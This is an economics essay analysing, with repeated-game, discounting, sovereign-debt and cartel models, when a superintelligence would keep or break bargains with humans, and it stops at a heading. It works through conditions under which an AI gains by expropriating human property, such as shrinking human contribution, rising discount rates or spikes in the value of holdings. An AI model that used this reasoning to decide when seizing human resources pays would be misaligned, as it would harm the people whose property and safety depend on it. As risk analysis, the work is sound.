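# How fast growth changes a superintelligence's incentive to keep its bargains with humans

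## The bargain and the temptation to break it

A superintelligence is an AI, or a group of AIs acting as one party, that is far more capable than humans at nearly every task. Writers who expect such a system often ask how humans could live beside it if its goals differ from theirs. Some propose a bargain that benefits both sides, which gives each a reason to keep its word. It is unclear how long that reason would last if the AI's economy grew many times faster than anything humans own. The AI might do better by keeping the bargain in the first year but by breaking it in the tenth, or the reverse.

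In a simple version of the bargain, the AI leaves humans their property, such as land, houses, company shares and data centres. In return, humans supply something the AI wants, such as labour, goods, or institutions like courts and markets. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give a smaller example, in which humans promise an AI some computing power for its own projects and the AI gives them the cure for a deadly cancer. They want the law to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that humans and AIs can make billions of such trades. They don't think the two sides could sign an enforceable contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach no one would be left to sue. They argue that peace depends instead on the value of future trades.

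That argument works only if humans have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein think people may keep a comparative advantage even after AIs outdo them at everything, because an AI's time could be so valuable elsewhere that it makes sense to leave some tasks to humans. But Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from people.

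When a party breaks a bargain for an immediate gain, game theorists call it defection, or breach. The breach at issue here is mostly expropriation, in which the AI takes what humans own. Saying that an AI "wants" or "gains" something describes its behavior and implies nothing about whether it is conscious.

### The test when nothing grows

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a one-shot game in which humans move first, producing either a large surplus of zinc for trade or just enough to subsist on. If they produce the surplus, the superintelligence always steals it, because stealing is better for it than trading and there are no later rounds. Humans' only counter is to threaten not to produce the surplus. In a longer relationship, that threat can change the outcome, because the AI can't steal zinc that humans haven't produced yet.

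In a repeated game, the same parties meet many times, and each can respond to what the other did before. The stakes are how much a party can gain or lose in one round. *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) explains the logic with a two-player "trust game". The first player decides whether to trust the second. If she doesn't, both get nothing. If she does, the second player can either honour her trust, in which case each gets 1, or betray it, in which case he gets 2 and she loses 1. If they play only once, he would betray her, so she doesn't trust him.

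If the game is repeated indefinitely and the first player trusts only until the first betrayal, the second player chooses between 1 in every round and 2 today with nothing afterwards. By betraying her, he gains one unit now and loses one in each later round. If he discounts the future at a rate r per round, a unit in every future round is worth 1/r to him today, so he honours her trust as long as r is below 100%.

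The same comparison carries over to humans and a superintelligence. Let human holdings, D, stand for the value to the AI of everything it could take from humans at a given date. The human contribution, B, is what the AI gains each year from cooperation and would lose after a breach. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which the AI marks down future gains. It includes the return the AI could earn by investing resources now and, as Gibbons and Henderson note, it also reflects the chance that the relationship will end anyway. The continuation value is the present value of all future gains from keeping the bargain. If B stays the same for ever, that value is

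B/(1+r) + B/(1+r)² + B/(1+r)³ + … = B/r

and keeping the bargain pays when

D ≤ B/r.

Suppose humans contribute 5 a year and the AI's discount rate is 5%. The continuation value is 5/0.05 = 100, so the bargain can protect human holdings of up to 100. If the AI seized 100 and invested it at 5%, it would earn 5 a year forever, the same amount humans already contribute. If humans held 101, the AI would do slightly better by taking everything. At a discount rate of 10%, the same contribution would protect holdings of only up to 50.

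Apart from the lost contribution, an AI that breaks the bargain also loses K, which includes all losses from fighting, the risk of failure, and punishment by others. K adds directly to what the bargain can protect, so the test becomes D ≤ B/r + K.

If the stakes stay constant, the AI's incentive to keep the bargain needs to be checked only once. An AI that finds the bargain worth keeping this year will find it worth keeping every later year, because the gains and losses will be the same.

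### What growth moves

Growth can change any of the four quantities, and it need not change them together. To work out its effect on the AI's incentive, we therefore need to know whose growth rate, g, is meant. Human holdings might soar in value if people own the land needed for robot factories. The human contribution might rise if better tools make workers more productive, or collapse if machines take over the work. What the AI would lose by breaking the bargain depends on whether human defences keep pace. The discount rate probably rises, since an AI that can multiply its capital quickly gives up more by waiting.

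As an illustration, suppose each change in the table happens once and the new values then hold for ever.

| Change | D | B | K | r | Most the bargain can protect | Does keeping it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5 | 0 | 5% | 100 | Yes, just |
| Holdings double | 200 | 5 | 0 | 5% | 100 | No |
| Holdings and contribution double | 200 | 10 | 0 | 5% | 200 | Yes, just |
| The discount rate doubles as well | 200 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 100 | No |
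| Contribution vanishes, breach becomes costly | 100 | 0 | 120 | 5% | 120 | Yes |

A contribution that keeps growing needs a further correction, because the divisor is then the growth-adjusted discount rate, r minus g.

Mohseni reaches a related result from a bargaining model. For an AI that doesn't care about humans, whether a deal that benefits both sides exists depends on what fraction of the AI's output would disappear without human cooperation, not on how much it can produce. If the AI becomes ten times as productive, its gain from cooperating rises tenfold, but so does what it could make alone, and the two effects cancel. If the AI becomes less dependent on humans, the fraction it would lose without them shrinks, with no offsetting effect.

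Mohseni also finds that the penalties humans can impose deter the AI less as its output grows, unless the penalties grow too. This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions that humans need part of a fixed stock of resources and that each unit of that stock is worth more to a more capable AI. If human holdings were worth the same to the AI however rich it became, a constant penalty would keep deterring theft.

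A record of good behaviour is weak evidence of how a partner will behave once its incentives can change. Gibbons and Henderson consider a partner whose temptation to break the bargain may jump permanently at some unknown date. If the partner is reasonably patient, it can be rational for both sides to cooperate until the jump and stop as soon as it comes. An AI could likewise keep its bargain for years and then break it without any change in its goals.

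### Shares of income and shares of wealth

Humanity's share of the economy can shrink while humanity grows richer. Suppose humans own 100 out of 1,000, their wealth grows at 3% a year, and everything else grows at 30%. After ten years they own about 134 out of roughly 12,500. They are a third richer, but their share has dropped from 10% to about 1%. The test uses the value of those holdings to the AI rather than their share of the total. People disagree about whether 134 would still tempt an AI that already has about 12,400.

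Forecasts of a shrinking human share can refer to labour's share, the fraction of each year's income paid to workers as wages, or to humanity's share of capital, the fraction of the world's productive wealth that humans own. Wages could fall to almost nothing as a fraction of income while people still owned every robot.

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain why labour's share of income would fall. Until now, capital and labour have needed each other. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so accumulating hammers lowers the return on hammers and makes hands more valuable. This has helped keep capital's share of income in developed countries between roughly 20% and 40%. Robots that can do all the work don't need workers, so they stay useful as they multiply, and their owners' share of income rises towards 100%.

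Workers' wages can rise even as their share of total income falls. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Trammell compares future workers with Italians. Italians together earn less than the rest of the world combined, but more than they would if they were the only people on Earth.

He also gives a reason why labour's share might stay high. People enjoy concerts partly because humans perform them. Suppose people can get at most ten units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most one from human-made ones, and that machines multiply without limit while the number of workers does not. Eventually another doubling of machine-made goods adds almost no satisfaction, while an extra hour of live music is worth as much as before. People then spend a growing share of their income on live music, and labour's share climbs towards 100%,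 even though they could live comfortably without any human-made goods.

Trammell doubts this will happen. Land and natural beaches are scarce too, an evening at a human concert takes time that could go to better entertainment, and inventors keep finding new things for capital to make. For example, original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today as new varieties multiplied. He says his arguments vary in rigour, but concludes that a taste for the human touch will probably slow the decline of labour's share without reversing it.

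Even if he is wrong about that, the bargain may not benefit much. In his example, human customers get the satisfaction. A superintelligence gains from a concert only if it has some use for concerts or can sell tickets to people who do, and it could have seized the ticket money instead. B could be near zero even if musicians earned most of the wages and most of the recorded income.

Trammell and Patel mostly assume that humans will own the capital, and they worry about which humans. In their account, the world eventually belongs to whoever starts out richest, saves the most, invests with the right appetite for risk and can commit to continuing that way. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected in a comment on the essay that the owners will probably be AIs. He argued that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, that AIs will know more about them than human investors do, and that the human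 share of capital will therefore fall to roughly zero. Trammell and Patel suggest that AIs may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy, which supports his objection.

The loss of work and the loss of ownership affect different terms in the test. When machines replace workers, B falls. When AIs out-invest humans, D grows more slowly than the economy but may well keep growing. What humans own also matters. Trammell and Patel regard a cheap house as nearly useless to an automated economy, whereas land could become very valuable if solar panels and robot factories start to fill the world.

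Humans' income from property gives an AI no reason to keep the bargain. If an AI pays humans 5 a year to use a data centre, it can stop paying by seizing the data centre. Rent is therefore a reason to steal the asset, so it counts towards D, not B. Mohseni discusses the economist Robin Hanson's idea that humans could live on retirement income from what they own, under a law that all parties accept. Such retirees would have large holdings and contribute almost nothing, so only the cost of breach would protect them.

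### The assumption that property rights hold

Hanson's retirees depend on the law, and so do the owners in Trammell and Patel's forecast. *Dos Capital*, a post by the blogger thezvi, lists premises that the forecast leaves unstated, including that humans remain the main holders of capital and that everyone respects private property indefinitely and at unlimited scale. Among the several sceptics the post quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, compares a human's legal title to an ownership claim written in crayon on an index card and waved at the sea. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, finds it odd that an AI with such fantastic abilities would still live under property law as understood in 2025.

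One reply is that AIs who own property would want property law for their own dealings, and robbing humans might damage that law. In the terms of the test, expropriation would carry a high K. thezvi answers that AIs could coordinate to take human property while respecting one another's, and that wealthy groups without power have often lost their property this way. The strength of the reply seems to depend on whether the AIs could clearly separate human property from their own. A superintelligence that acts as one party might have no one else whose trust it could lose.

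Mohseni points out more generally that rights to contract and to own property support repeated trade only while trade is worth more to the AI than defecting. Once humans have lost their leverage, a law could bind the AI only if another AI or some constraint inside the AI itself enforced it. Property rights might still hold, but a forecast of human wealth can't take that for granted here, because it is uncertain whether the AI would respect them.

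Some writers expect a superintelligence to leave human property alone, because that property will become tiny compared with the AI's own wealth and won't be worth a fight. Others expect it to stop paying people and take what they own, because an AI that needs nothing from people loses nothing by taking even the little they have.

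## How growth changes the value of keeping a promise

Both predictions depend on amounts that change from year to year. The constant-stakes test, D ≤ B/r + K, assumes that the human contribution stays the same forever, so it undervalues a contribution that grows and overvalues one that shrinks. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume for now that the AI loses only the human contribution if it breaks the bargain, so K is zero. The growth rates and returns in the examples below are illustrative, not forecasts.

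### The growth-adjusted test

Suppose humans will contribute B next year and their contribution then grows at a rate g. To an AI with discount rate r, everything they will ever contribute is worth

V = B/(1+r) + B(1+g)/(1+r)² + B(1+g)²/(1+r)³ + …

Each term is the one before it multiplied by (1+g)/(1+r). Multiplying the whole series by that factor therefore gives the same series without its first term, so subtracting the new series from the old one leaves only the first term:

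V − V(1+g)/(1+r) = B/(1+r).

Multiplying both sides by 1+r gives V(r − g) = B, and so

V = B/(r − g).

This holds only if g is smaller than r. Otherwise the terms never shrink and the sum has no limit.

Continuous time gives the same formula. If humans contribute at a rate B today and both rates compound continuously, then

V = ∫₀^∞ B·e^(gt)·e^(−rt) dt = B/(r − g).

A superintelligence does at least as well by keeping the bargain when D ≤ B/(r − g), where D is the value of the human holdings it could seize, B is the humans' current yearly contribution, r is the discount rate and g is the contribution's growth rate. At a discount rate of 5%, a flat contribution is worth 1/0.05 = 20 times its yearly amount. The multiple is 1/0.02 = 50 if the contribution grows at 3% a year, and 1/0.10 = 10 if it shrinks at 5% a year. A contribution of 5 a year can therefore protect holdings of up to 100 if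 it is flat, 250 if it is growing and 50 if it is shrinking at these rates.

Growth in the contribution raises the bargain's value in the same way that greater patience in the AI would. An AI with a 5% discount rate values a contribution growing at 3% a year as much as an AI with a 2% discount rate values a flat one. But growth also puts more of the value far in the future. At a 5% discount rate, half the value of the flat contribution arrives within about 14 years, while half the value of the growing one takes about 36. If the AI expected growth to stop after twenty years, the contribution would be worth about 30 times its current annual amount, rather than the 50 times it would be worth if growth never stopped.

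The formula compares breaching today with never breaching. It doesn't show whether the AI would do even better by waiting for a good moment to breach.

The g in the formula is the growth rate of the human contribution. If the AI's economy grows by 30% a year while people supply the same hours of the same work, g is zero. g equals the economy's growth rate only if humans keep contributing the same fraction of the AI's output, which is the fraction Mohseni's bargaining model depends on. If that fraction falls by a fifth each year while the economy grows by 30%, the contribution grows by only 4%, because 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04. If the fraction falls by a quarter each year, the contribution shrinks by 2.5% a year.

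The growth of the AI's economy does affect the test, but mostly through r.

### Why a patient AI still discounts

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* gives a reason to expect a superintelligence to have a low discount rate. Unlike humans, a digital mind can be backed up and has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies ahead of it. The paper uses this in a model where the AI is too strong for humans to punish or escape. Each year the AI can tax people, taking part of what they produce, or steal everything. If it steals everything, people lose their reason to produce much and there is less to take in every later year, so a sufficiently patient AI prefers the tax.

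In that model, suppose stealing yields 100 at once and 2 in each later year, while taxing yields 10 every year. By taxing, the AI gives up 90 now and gains 8 in each later year. Taxing is the better choice if 8/r is at least 90, so the discount rate r has to be below about 8.9%. A patient AI might seem to meet this condition easily.

Even a patient AI may gain more by breaking a bargain if it can invest what it seizes. Suppose an AI has no preference for sooner over later, cares only about how much it will own in twenty years, and earns 30% a year on whatever it invests. If it seizes 100 from humans today and reinvests the returns, it will own about 19,000. If it keeps a bargain that brings in 5 a year and invests each payment as it arrives, it will own about 3,150. Humans would have to contribute 30 a year to make the bargain as good as theft over the long run. The AI behaves as if it discounted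 the future at 30% because it gives up a 30% return for each year it waits.

An AI that wants its resources soon and one that wants them in a thousand years should rank keeping and breaking a promise the same way, as long as both can invest at the same return. Each would take whichever option leaves it richer and then choose when to spend. A long life therefore doesn't by itself determine whether an AI keeps its promises. Patience matters again when good investments run out.

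The present value of a human contribution, as a multiple of its current annual amount, is 1 divided by the gap between the rate of return and the contribution's growth rate. At a 30% return, a flat contribution is worth 3.3 times its current annual amount. A contribution growing at 28% a year is worth 50 times, the same as one growing at 3% when the return is 5%. So fast economic growth doesn't weaken the bargain if the human contribution grows almost as fast. If the contribution lags, its value falls steeply, to 20 times at 25% growth and 10 times at 20% growth.

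The relevant return, r, is what the AI could earn on a little more capital. If new inventions are driving 30% growth while another warehouse or tonne of copper adds hardly anything, r would be well below 30%. But r could also be higher than the productive return on capital. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households who expect AI to take over human work, and whose share of the AI labour will depend on their wealth when the technology arrives. They compete to be rich by then, and in the main scenarios one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. The households accept lower productive returns on their capital to improve their position. An AI with rivals could have a similar reason to want resources early, but a superintelligence that already acts as one party and has no rivals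 would not.

A fast boom must end eventually, and its expected length also affects how much future human contributions are worth today. Suppose the return will be 30% a year for another twenty years and 3% after that. A constant yearly contribution from humans is then worth about 3.5 times its annual amount, hardly more than if the boom were permanent. With only five years of boom left, it is worth about 11 times its annual amount.

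### The Ramsey rule

Resources may also matter less to an AI once it has plenty of them. A person with one loaf values a second loaf more than a person with a hundred values another. Economists combine this effect with impatience in the Ramsey rule:

discount rate = pure time preference + curvature × growth.

Pure time preference is the rate at which the AI discounts a benefit just because it comes later. Curvature measures how quickly extra resources lose value as the AI spends more on its goals. With a curvature of 2, for example, an extra unit loses about 2% of its value when spending rises by 1%. The discount rate is pure time preference plus curvature times the growth rate of that spending. If pure time preference is 2%, curvature is 1 and spending grows at 3% a year, the discount rate is 2% + 1 × 3% = 5%.

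Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use the rule to argue that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected advanced AI. They count the probability of death as part of time discounting, so people who feared that AI would kill them would have less reason to save. Rapid growth raises the rule's other term, since people who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save.

This rule and the investment return can look like two different definitions of r, and governments disagree over which to use. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) examined whether the rates the UK Treasury uses to judge public projects should still be based on society's time preference or instead on what the money could earn elsewhere, a question the Treasury had asked them. They found that official bodies around the world have thought hard about discounting and often reached different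 conclusions.

If an AI can invest freely, the two answers should be the same. An AI that can earn 30% but discounts its future spending at only 10% gains by spending less now and investing more. Its spending then grows faster, which raises the Ramsey rate, and it keeps adjusting until the Ramsey rate is also 30%. With a pure time preference of 2% and a curvature of 1, that happens when spending grows at 28% a year, or at 14% with a curvature of 2.

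Suppose the human contribution grows in step with that spending. The Ramsey rule then turns the growth-adjusted discount rate into

r − g = pure time preference + (curvature − 1) × g.

With a pure time preference of 2% and a curvature of 1, the contribution is worth 50 years of itself whether the economy grows at 3% or at 28%. At a curvature of 2, faster growth lowers the contribution's value, from 20 years of itself when growth is 3% to only about 6 when growth is 14%. Below 1, faster growth raises the value. At a curvature of one half, the contribution is worth 200 years of itself when growth is 3%, and its value is no longer finite once growth reaches 4%.

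A hypothetical AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would value resources linearly, because the trillionth paperclip is worth as much to it as the first. If it can earn 30% a year, it can make 1.3 times as many paperclips by waiting a year, so it reinvests everything instead of making paperclips now. It therefore discounts what humans will give it next year at 30%, as any other investor would, even though the Ramsey rule seems to give it a discount rate equal to its pure time preference, which could be zero. A constant yearly contribution from humans is still worth only 3.3 years of contributions, even if it continues forever.

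That AI's economy would grow at 30%. If the human contribution somehow kept pace, each future year's contribution would be worth as much today as the first year's. An AI planning to start making paperclips in a hundred years would value the bargain at a hundred times that amount, or a thousand times if it planned to start in a thousand years. Here a long horizon does make the AI more cooperative, but only because the contribution grows as fast as anything the AI could invest in.

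### What happens when holdings grow too

Dividing both sides of the test by B gives

D/B ≤ 1/(r − g).

The left side is the number of years of human contribution that would equal what the AI could seize. The right side is the value of continuing the bargain, also measured in years of human contribution. If the left side starts out smaller, the bargain survives until growth makes the left side larger than the right.

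Suppose the AI's economy grows 28% a year and its investment return is 30%. Humans start with holdings of 10 and contribute 5 a year, so D/B is 2. The table shows three possibilities.

| What grows with the economy | D/B at the start | D/B after ten years | Years of contribution the bargain is worth | Does keeping it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings and contribution | 2 | 2 | 50 | Yes, throughout |
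| Holdings only | 2 | 23.6 | 3.3 | For two years, then no |
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 3.3 | Yes, throughout |

If humans' holdings and contribution both grow as fast as the economy, what the AI could gain by breaking its bargain grows nearly twelvefold in ten years, but so does what it would lose. Comparing the two therefore gives the same result every year.

If only the holdings grow, D/B rises by 28% a year and crosses 3.3 in the third year. Humans contribute as much as before, but what they own has become too valuable for their contribution to protect. Slower growth gives them longer. If D/B starts at half the highest level at which the bargain holds, it reaches that level in about 23 years when it rises by 3% a year, compared with under three years at 28%.

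If neither grows, D/B stays constant while humanity's share of the economy shrinks. The AI may come to regard human property as negligible, but it would regard the human contribution as negligible too. The small size of human holdings protects them only if the AI would lose something by a breach that doesn't shrink along with them, such as K.

A starting D/B of 2 is a lenient assumption. At a D/B of 20, only the bargain in which holdings and contribution both grow would survive, and the other two would fail on the first day. With a discount rate of 5% and no growth, a bargain with a D/B of 20 just survives. An acceleration in the AI's economy can therefore break a bargain by raising r, even if nothing changes on the human side.

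How much a higher discount rate threatens the bargain depends on what people own. Suppose they own data centres that the AI could use or trade at their full price of 80, whatever the discount rate. If people contribute 5 a year, their contributions are worth 100 to the AI at a discount rate of 5%, so the bargain holds. At 30% they are worth only 16.7, so it fails. Now suppose people instead own land that the AI can't sell or build on, but that would save it 4 a year in rent for ever. The land is worth 80 to the AI at 5% and only 13.3 at 30%, because a higher discount rate reduces the value of future rent as well as future contributions. The bargain holds at both rates, since the rent saved is less than the 5 a year people contribute. Faster growth should therefore most endanger things an AI can quickly turn into more capital, such as chips, power stations and land it can build on.

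### When the benefit grows as fast as the discount rate

If g is at least r, the formula breaks down because the contribution has no finite value, and no amount of human property seems able to tempt the AI to break its bargain. Economists faced the same puzzle in a long debate over why countries repay their debts.

A lender can rarely seize a foreign government's assets, so governments may repay because defaulting would make it hard to borrow again. Bulow and Rogoff (1989) argued in *Sovereign Debt* that, under fairly general conditions, this concern for reputation can't support lending to small countries, and that such lending has to rest on direct sanctions. In their account, a country that defaults loses the right to borrow but can still save, and savings can serve the same purpose as loans.

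Suppose a country owes 100 at 5% interest, and lenders will never let it owe more than 100. It plans to pay 45 next year, which covers the interest and cuts the debt to 60. The year after, it owes 63 and borrows back up to 100, which gives it 37 to spend. If it defaults today, it can put 40 in the bank next year instead of paying 45, which leaves it 5 more to spend. The year after, the 40 has grown to 42, and it can spend that instead of 37, so it is again 5 better off. The country saves when it would have repaid and withdraws when it would have borrowed, and each year it keeps the interest on the 100. Lenders who foresee this wouldn't lend in the first place.

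A country gains by defaulting only if its debt limit grows more slowly than the interest rate. Suppose it has borrowed up to its limit of 100 at 5% interest, so it will owe 105 next year. If lenders raise the limit by 5% a year, it can borrow the full 105 and keep covering old debt with new loans, so it gains nothing by defaulting. If they raise the limit by only 3%, it can borrow 103 and has to pay the other 2 itself, which makes default tempting.

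Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2009), in *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt*, model the case that Bulow and Rogoff left out. Bulow and Rogoff took the interest rate as given and assumed that a borrower's future income has a finite present value, which requires interest to outpace growth in the long run. Hellwig and Lorenzoni let the interest rate adjust. In their simplest example, two groups of people take turns having good and bad years while everyone's income grows at a steady rate. Nobody can be forced to repay, and a defaulter can still save but never borrow again. The interest rate settles at the economy's growth rate, where a defaulter's savings earn too little to make default worthwhile and people can always repay old loans with new ones. They prove that debt enforced only by the threat of losing credit requires that each borrower be able to cover the most they can owe by borrowing again.

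Such debt is fragile. Hellwig and Lorenzoni show that it works like a bubble, or like unbacked paper money, which people accept because they expect others to accept it later. In their model, it is always possible that nobody lends. The economy can also drift towards that outcome, because borrowers who expect lenders to tighten credit limits have less reason to repay today.

A superintelligence that can save and invest on its own looks much more like Bulow and Rogoff's defaulting country. If humans offer it only things that it could get for itself with what it stole, it loses nothing when they stop cooperating. Computing power is one example, since an AI that seized the data centres would have it anyway. Only what the AI can't replace counts towards B. If humans offer nothing of that kind, the bargain depends on K alone, which corresponds to the direct sanctions that Bulow and Rogoff thought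 lenders must rely on.

Hellwig and Lorenzoni's result holds only if a defaulter earns poor returns on its savings, but a booming AI economy would probably offer excellent ones. If all growth comes from reinvestment at a constant return, an economy can't grow faster than that return, because it can't reinvest more than it earns. For example, an economy that earns 30% and reinvests nine-tenths of it grows at 27%. Hellwig and Lorenzoni note that their result is harder to sustain when people can accumulate capital and trade it freely, unless some friction limits them.

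Interest rates could still be lower than the growth rate in an AI boom. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to almost zero, but the extra return that investors get for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. An AI willing to bear the risk of owning productive capital would therefore still expect to earn much more than 11%. An AI that dislikes risk might highly value a human contribution that was guaranteed in good times and bad, but one that rose and fell with the economy would be about as risky as shares.

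Even where g equals r, the contribution has infinite value to the AI only if the AI believes it will keep pace forever. If the AI expected the contribution to keep pace for forty years and then vanish, the bargain would be worth forty years of contribution. If it saw a 10% chance each year that some invention would make humans useless to it, the bargain would be worth about ten years of contribution.

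## Repeated games whose stakes rise or fall

The growth-adjusted test assumes that the human contribution grows at a steady rate, which is unlikely during an AI boom. Human property might become unusually valuable for a year, or the AI might foresee that people will soon be less useful to it. Much of what economists know about promises under changing stakes comes from studying cartels. Firms in a cartel agree to keep prices high, but no court will enforce the agreement, so it holds only while no firm gains by undercutting the others.

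### A temporary boom

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, asked when a cartel member is most tempted to cheat. In their basic model, identical firms sell the same product. Demand varies randomly each period, and every firm observes it before setting its price. Buyers go to the cheapest seller, so a firm that prices just below the cartel takes the whole market for one period. The other firms then sell at cost forever, so no firm makes a profit again.

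In a cartel of N firms, a cheater collects the profits of all N, so it gains N − 1 times its usual share. It then loses its share of all later cartel profits. Because demand in one period is unrelated to demand in the next, a boom raises the gain from cheating but does not change the expected loss.

Suppose two firms each earn 10 in a slump and 30 in a boom at the full cartel price, and slumps and booms are equally likely. The firms discount the future at 80% per period. The example uses such a high rate because a two-firm cartel facing constant demand would survive any rate up to 100%, and at a much lower rate neither firm would cheat even in a boom. Average future profits of 20 are worth 20/0.8 = 25 today, and a firm that cheats loses them. Cheating in a slump would gain it only 10, so it keeps to the agreement, but in a boom it would gain 30, so it cheats.

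If the boom were permanent, the future would be worth 30/0.8 = 37.5 and the cartel would hold. Large stakes break the agreement only if they are large compared with what the firms expect later.

The firms can keep the cartel going in a boom by lowering the price until cheating no longer pays. In the example, each firm's boom profit has to fall from 30 to about 16.7. The cut has to be this large because it also lowers profits in future booms, which leaves firms with less to lose by cheating. Rotemberg and Saloner call this a price war, although every firm is following the agreement and none is being punished.

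A superintelligence could face a similar spike. Suppose future human contributions are worth 100 to it, and human holdings are normally worth 60. A shortage of chips then makes human-owned data centres so valuable that total holdings are worth 120 for a year. The AI would keep the bargain in an ordinary year but does better by breaking it in this one. Humans could respond as the cartel does, by reducing the gain from breaking the bargain. If they gave the AI 20 of the 120, it could seize only the remaining 100, which is no more than the future contributions it would lose.

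The evidence for the cartel model is suggestive. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, the working paper behind the article, Rotemberg and Saloner (1984) studied American railroads carrying grain from Chicago to New York in the 1880s. The worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, when the railroads carried between 5.1 and 7.7 million bushels of wheat a year. In the other four years they never carried more than 4.1 million. The price wars could have attracted that traffic, so Rotemberg and Saloner also looked for other causes of high demand. The rival lake route stayed closed longest in 1881 and 1885, and the 1884 harvest was much larger than the previous year's. But the record covers only seven years on one route. A broader study of American manufacturing, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, found little support for price wars in either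 booms or recessions, though prices moved against the business cycle more in high-margin industries than in others, as the model predicts.

### A change that everyone foresees

When demand is random, every boom is a surprise and probably won't last. Rotemberg and Saloner noted that if firms knew future demand would also be high, the threat of losing those profits might keep them to their agreement. Five years later, in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, Haltiwanger and Harrington studied firms that can foresee changes in demand. In their model, demand rises to a peak and falls in a repeating cycle, and every firm knows the timing.

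The gain from cheating is still greatest when demand peaks, but the loss now depends on where demand is heading. A firm that cheats while demand is rising loses the cartel's profits from the best years, which are also the nearest and so the least discounted. If demand is falling, the nearest years are lean ones, and cheating loses the firm less. Haltiwanger and Harrington conclude that cartels are hardest to sustain in recessions, and that at the same level of demand the price is lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

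Suppose the two firms from the earlier example now face demand that follows a fixed cycle of four periods, and they still discount at 80% per period. Cheating doubles a firm's profit for one period, so the gain equals the profit it was already making. The third column shows what the cheater would lose, and the fourth the most each firm can earn without making cheating worthwhile.

| Demand | Profit per firm at the full cartel price | Value of the future profits at risk | Most each firm can earn |
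|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 24.1 | 10 |
| Rising | 20 | 23.4 | 20 |
| Peak | 30 | 21.1 | 21.1 |
| Falling | 20 | 18.9 | 18.9 |

Demand is the same in the second and fourth rows, and so is the gain from undercutting the full cartel price, but the firms can keep that price only in the row where demand is rising. They must cut the price most at the peak, because the gain from undercutting is largest then and demand is about to fall.

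This removes most of the apparent conflict between the two models. In *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, Fabra (2003) observes that firms in Rotemberg and Saloner's model expect demand to fall after a boom, because the next period should be average. In both models, today's gain is tempting because firms expect to earn less in the future. Continued market growth should therefore help cartels, and Capuano (2002) finds that, other things equal, demand growth lets less patient firms sustain one.

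An AI has a reason to break its bargain with people while they are still useful if it expects them to become obsolete, and a reason to wait if it expects them to become more useful.

The loss from cheating also depends on how well the cheater would do afterwards. Haltiwanger and Harrington's model leaves this out, because its firms earn nothing in a price war. Fabra supposes instead that no firm can produce more than a fixed amount. In a boom, the other firms can't produce enough to supply the whole market, so even a firm being punished earns a good profit. If capacity is tight enough, Haltiwanger and Harrington's result reverses, and cartels are hardest to sustain while demand is rising. Knittel and Lepore (2006), in *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels*, let firms choose their capacity and find the same reversal when capacity is expensive, because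 firms then build little of it. A superintelligence that would prosper without humans may well resemble the punished firm in Fabra's model.

### Enlarging the pie or taking a larger slice

Demand in the cartel models changes for reasons outside the firms' control, but humans and an AI that cooperate may themselves create much of what the AI could later steal. Delgado-Vega and Lee (2024) study a game with this feature in *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict*. Two parties, A and B, own shares of a pie. In every period, each party earns its share of the pie's current size, and both choose simultaneously whether to contribute to the pie or grab a larger share.

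Each contribution adds a fixed amount ω to the pie. A party that grabs while the other contributes takes a fraction κ of the pie from it. If both grab, the result is a stalemate and the shares stay where they were. Let P be the size of the pie and s the share that A owns. Let a be 1 for a party that contributes and 0 for one that grabs. Then

P(new) = P + ω(a_A + a_B)

s(new) = s + κ(a_B − a_A),

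with s always kept between 0 and 1. Nothing makes the pie shrink.

Compared with contributing, grabbing leaves A with κ more of the pie but makes the pie smaller by ω. A earns more this period by grabbing, whatever B does, if

κ(P + ω) > sω, or equivalently P > (ω/κ)s − ω.

Only the left side of the first inequality grows with the pie. Suppose each contribution adds 10, a successful grab moves one-sixteenth of the pie, and each party owns half. The critical size is then 16 × 10 × ½ − 10 = 70. When the pie is 65, each party earns 42.5 if both contribute, and a party that grabs alone earns 42.2. Both therefore contribute, and the pie grows to 85. Each would now earn 52.5 if both contributed, but a party that grabbed alone would earn 53.4. Both therefore grab, their shares stay the same, and each earns 42.5 forever.

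Two patient parties could normally avoid this by threatening to end cooperation after the first grab. Delgado-Vega and Lee show that the threat fails here because the pie never shrinks and a party that grabs once can keep its larger share by continuing to grab. The gain from grabbing therefore grows with the pie, while continued cooperation adds 20 per period whatever the pie's size. In the example, no threat could keep both parties contributing once the pie passed about 3,300 at a discount rate of 5%, or about 16,000 at 1%.

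So far patience still helps, but both parties can see that limit coming. Just before they reach it, they have no future cooperation left to lose, so each contributes only if the contribution benefits it even without later cooperation. Because they know this, they have no cooperation to lose one step earlier either, and the same reasoning applies at every step back to 70. At that point each party is comparing two permanent incomes. A lower discount rate multiplies both by the same factor, so it can't change which is larger.

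### Who stops first

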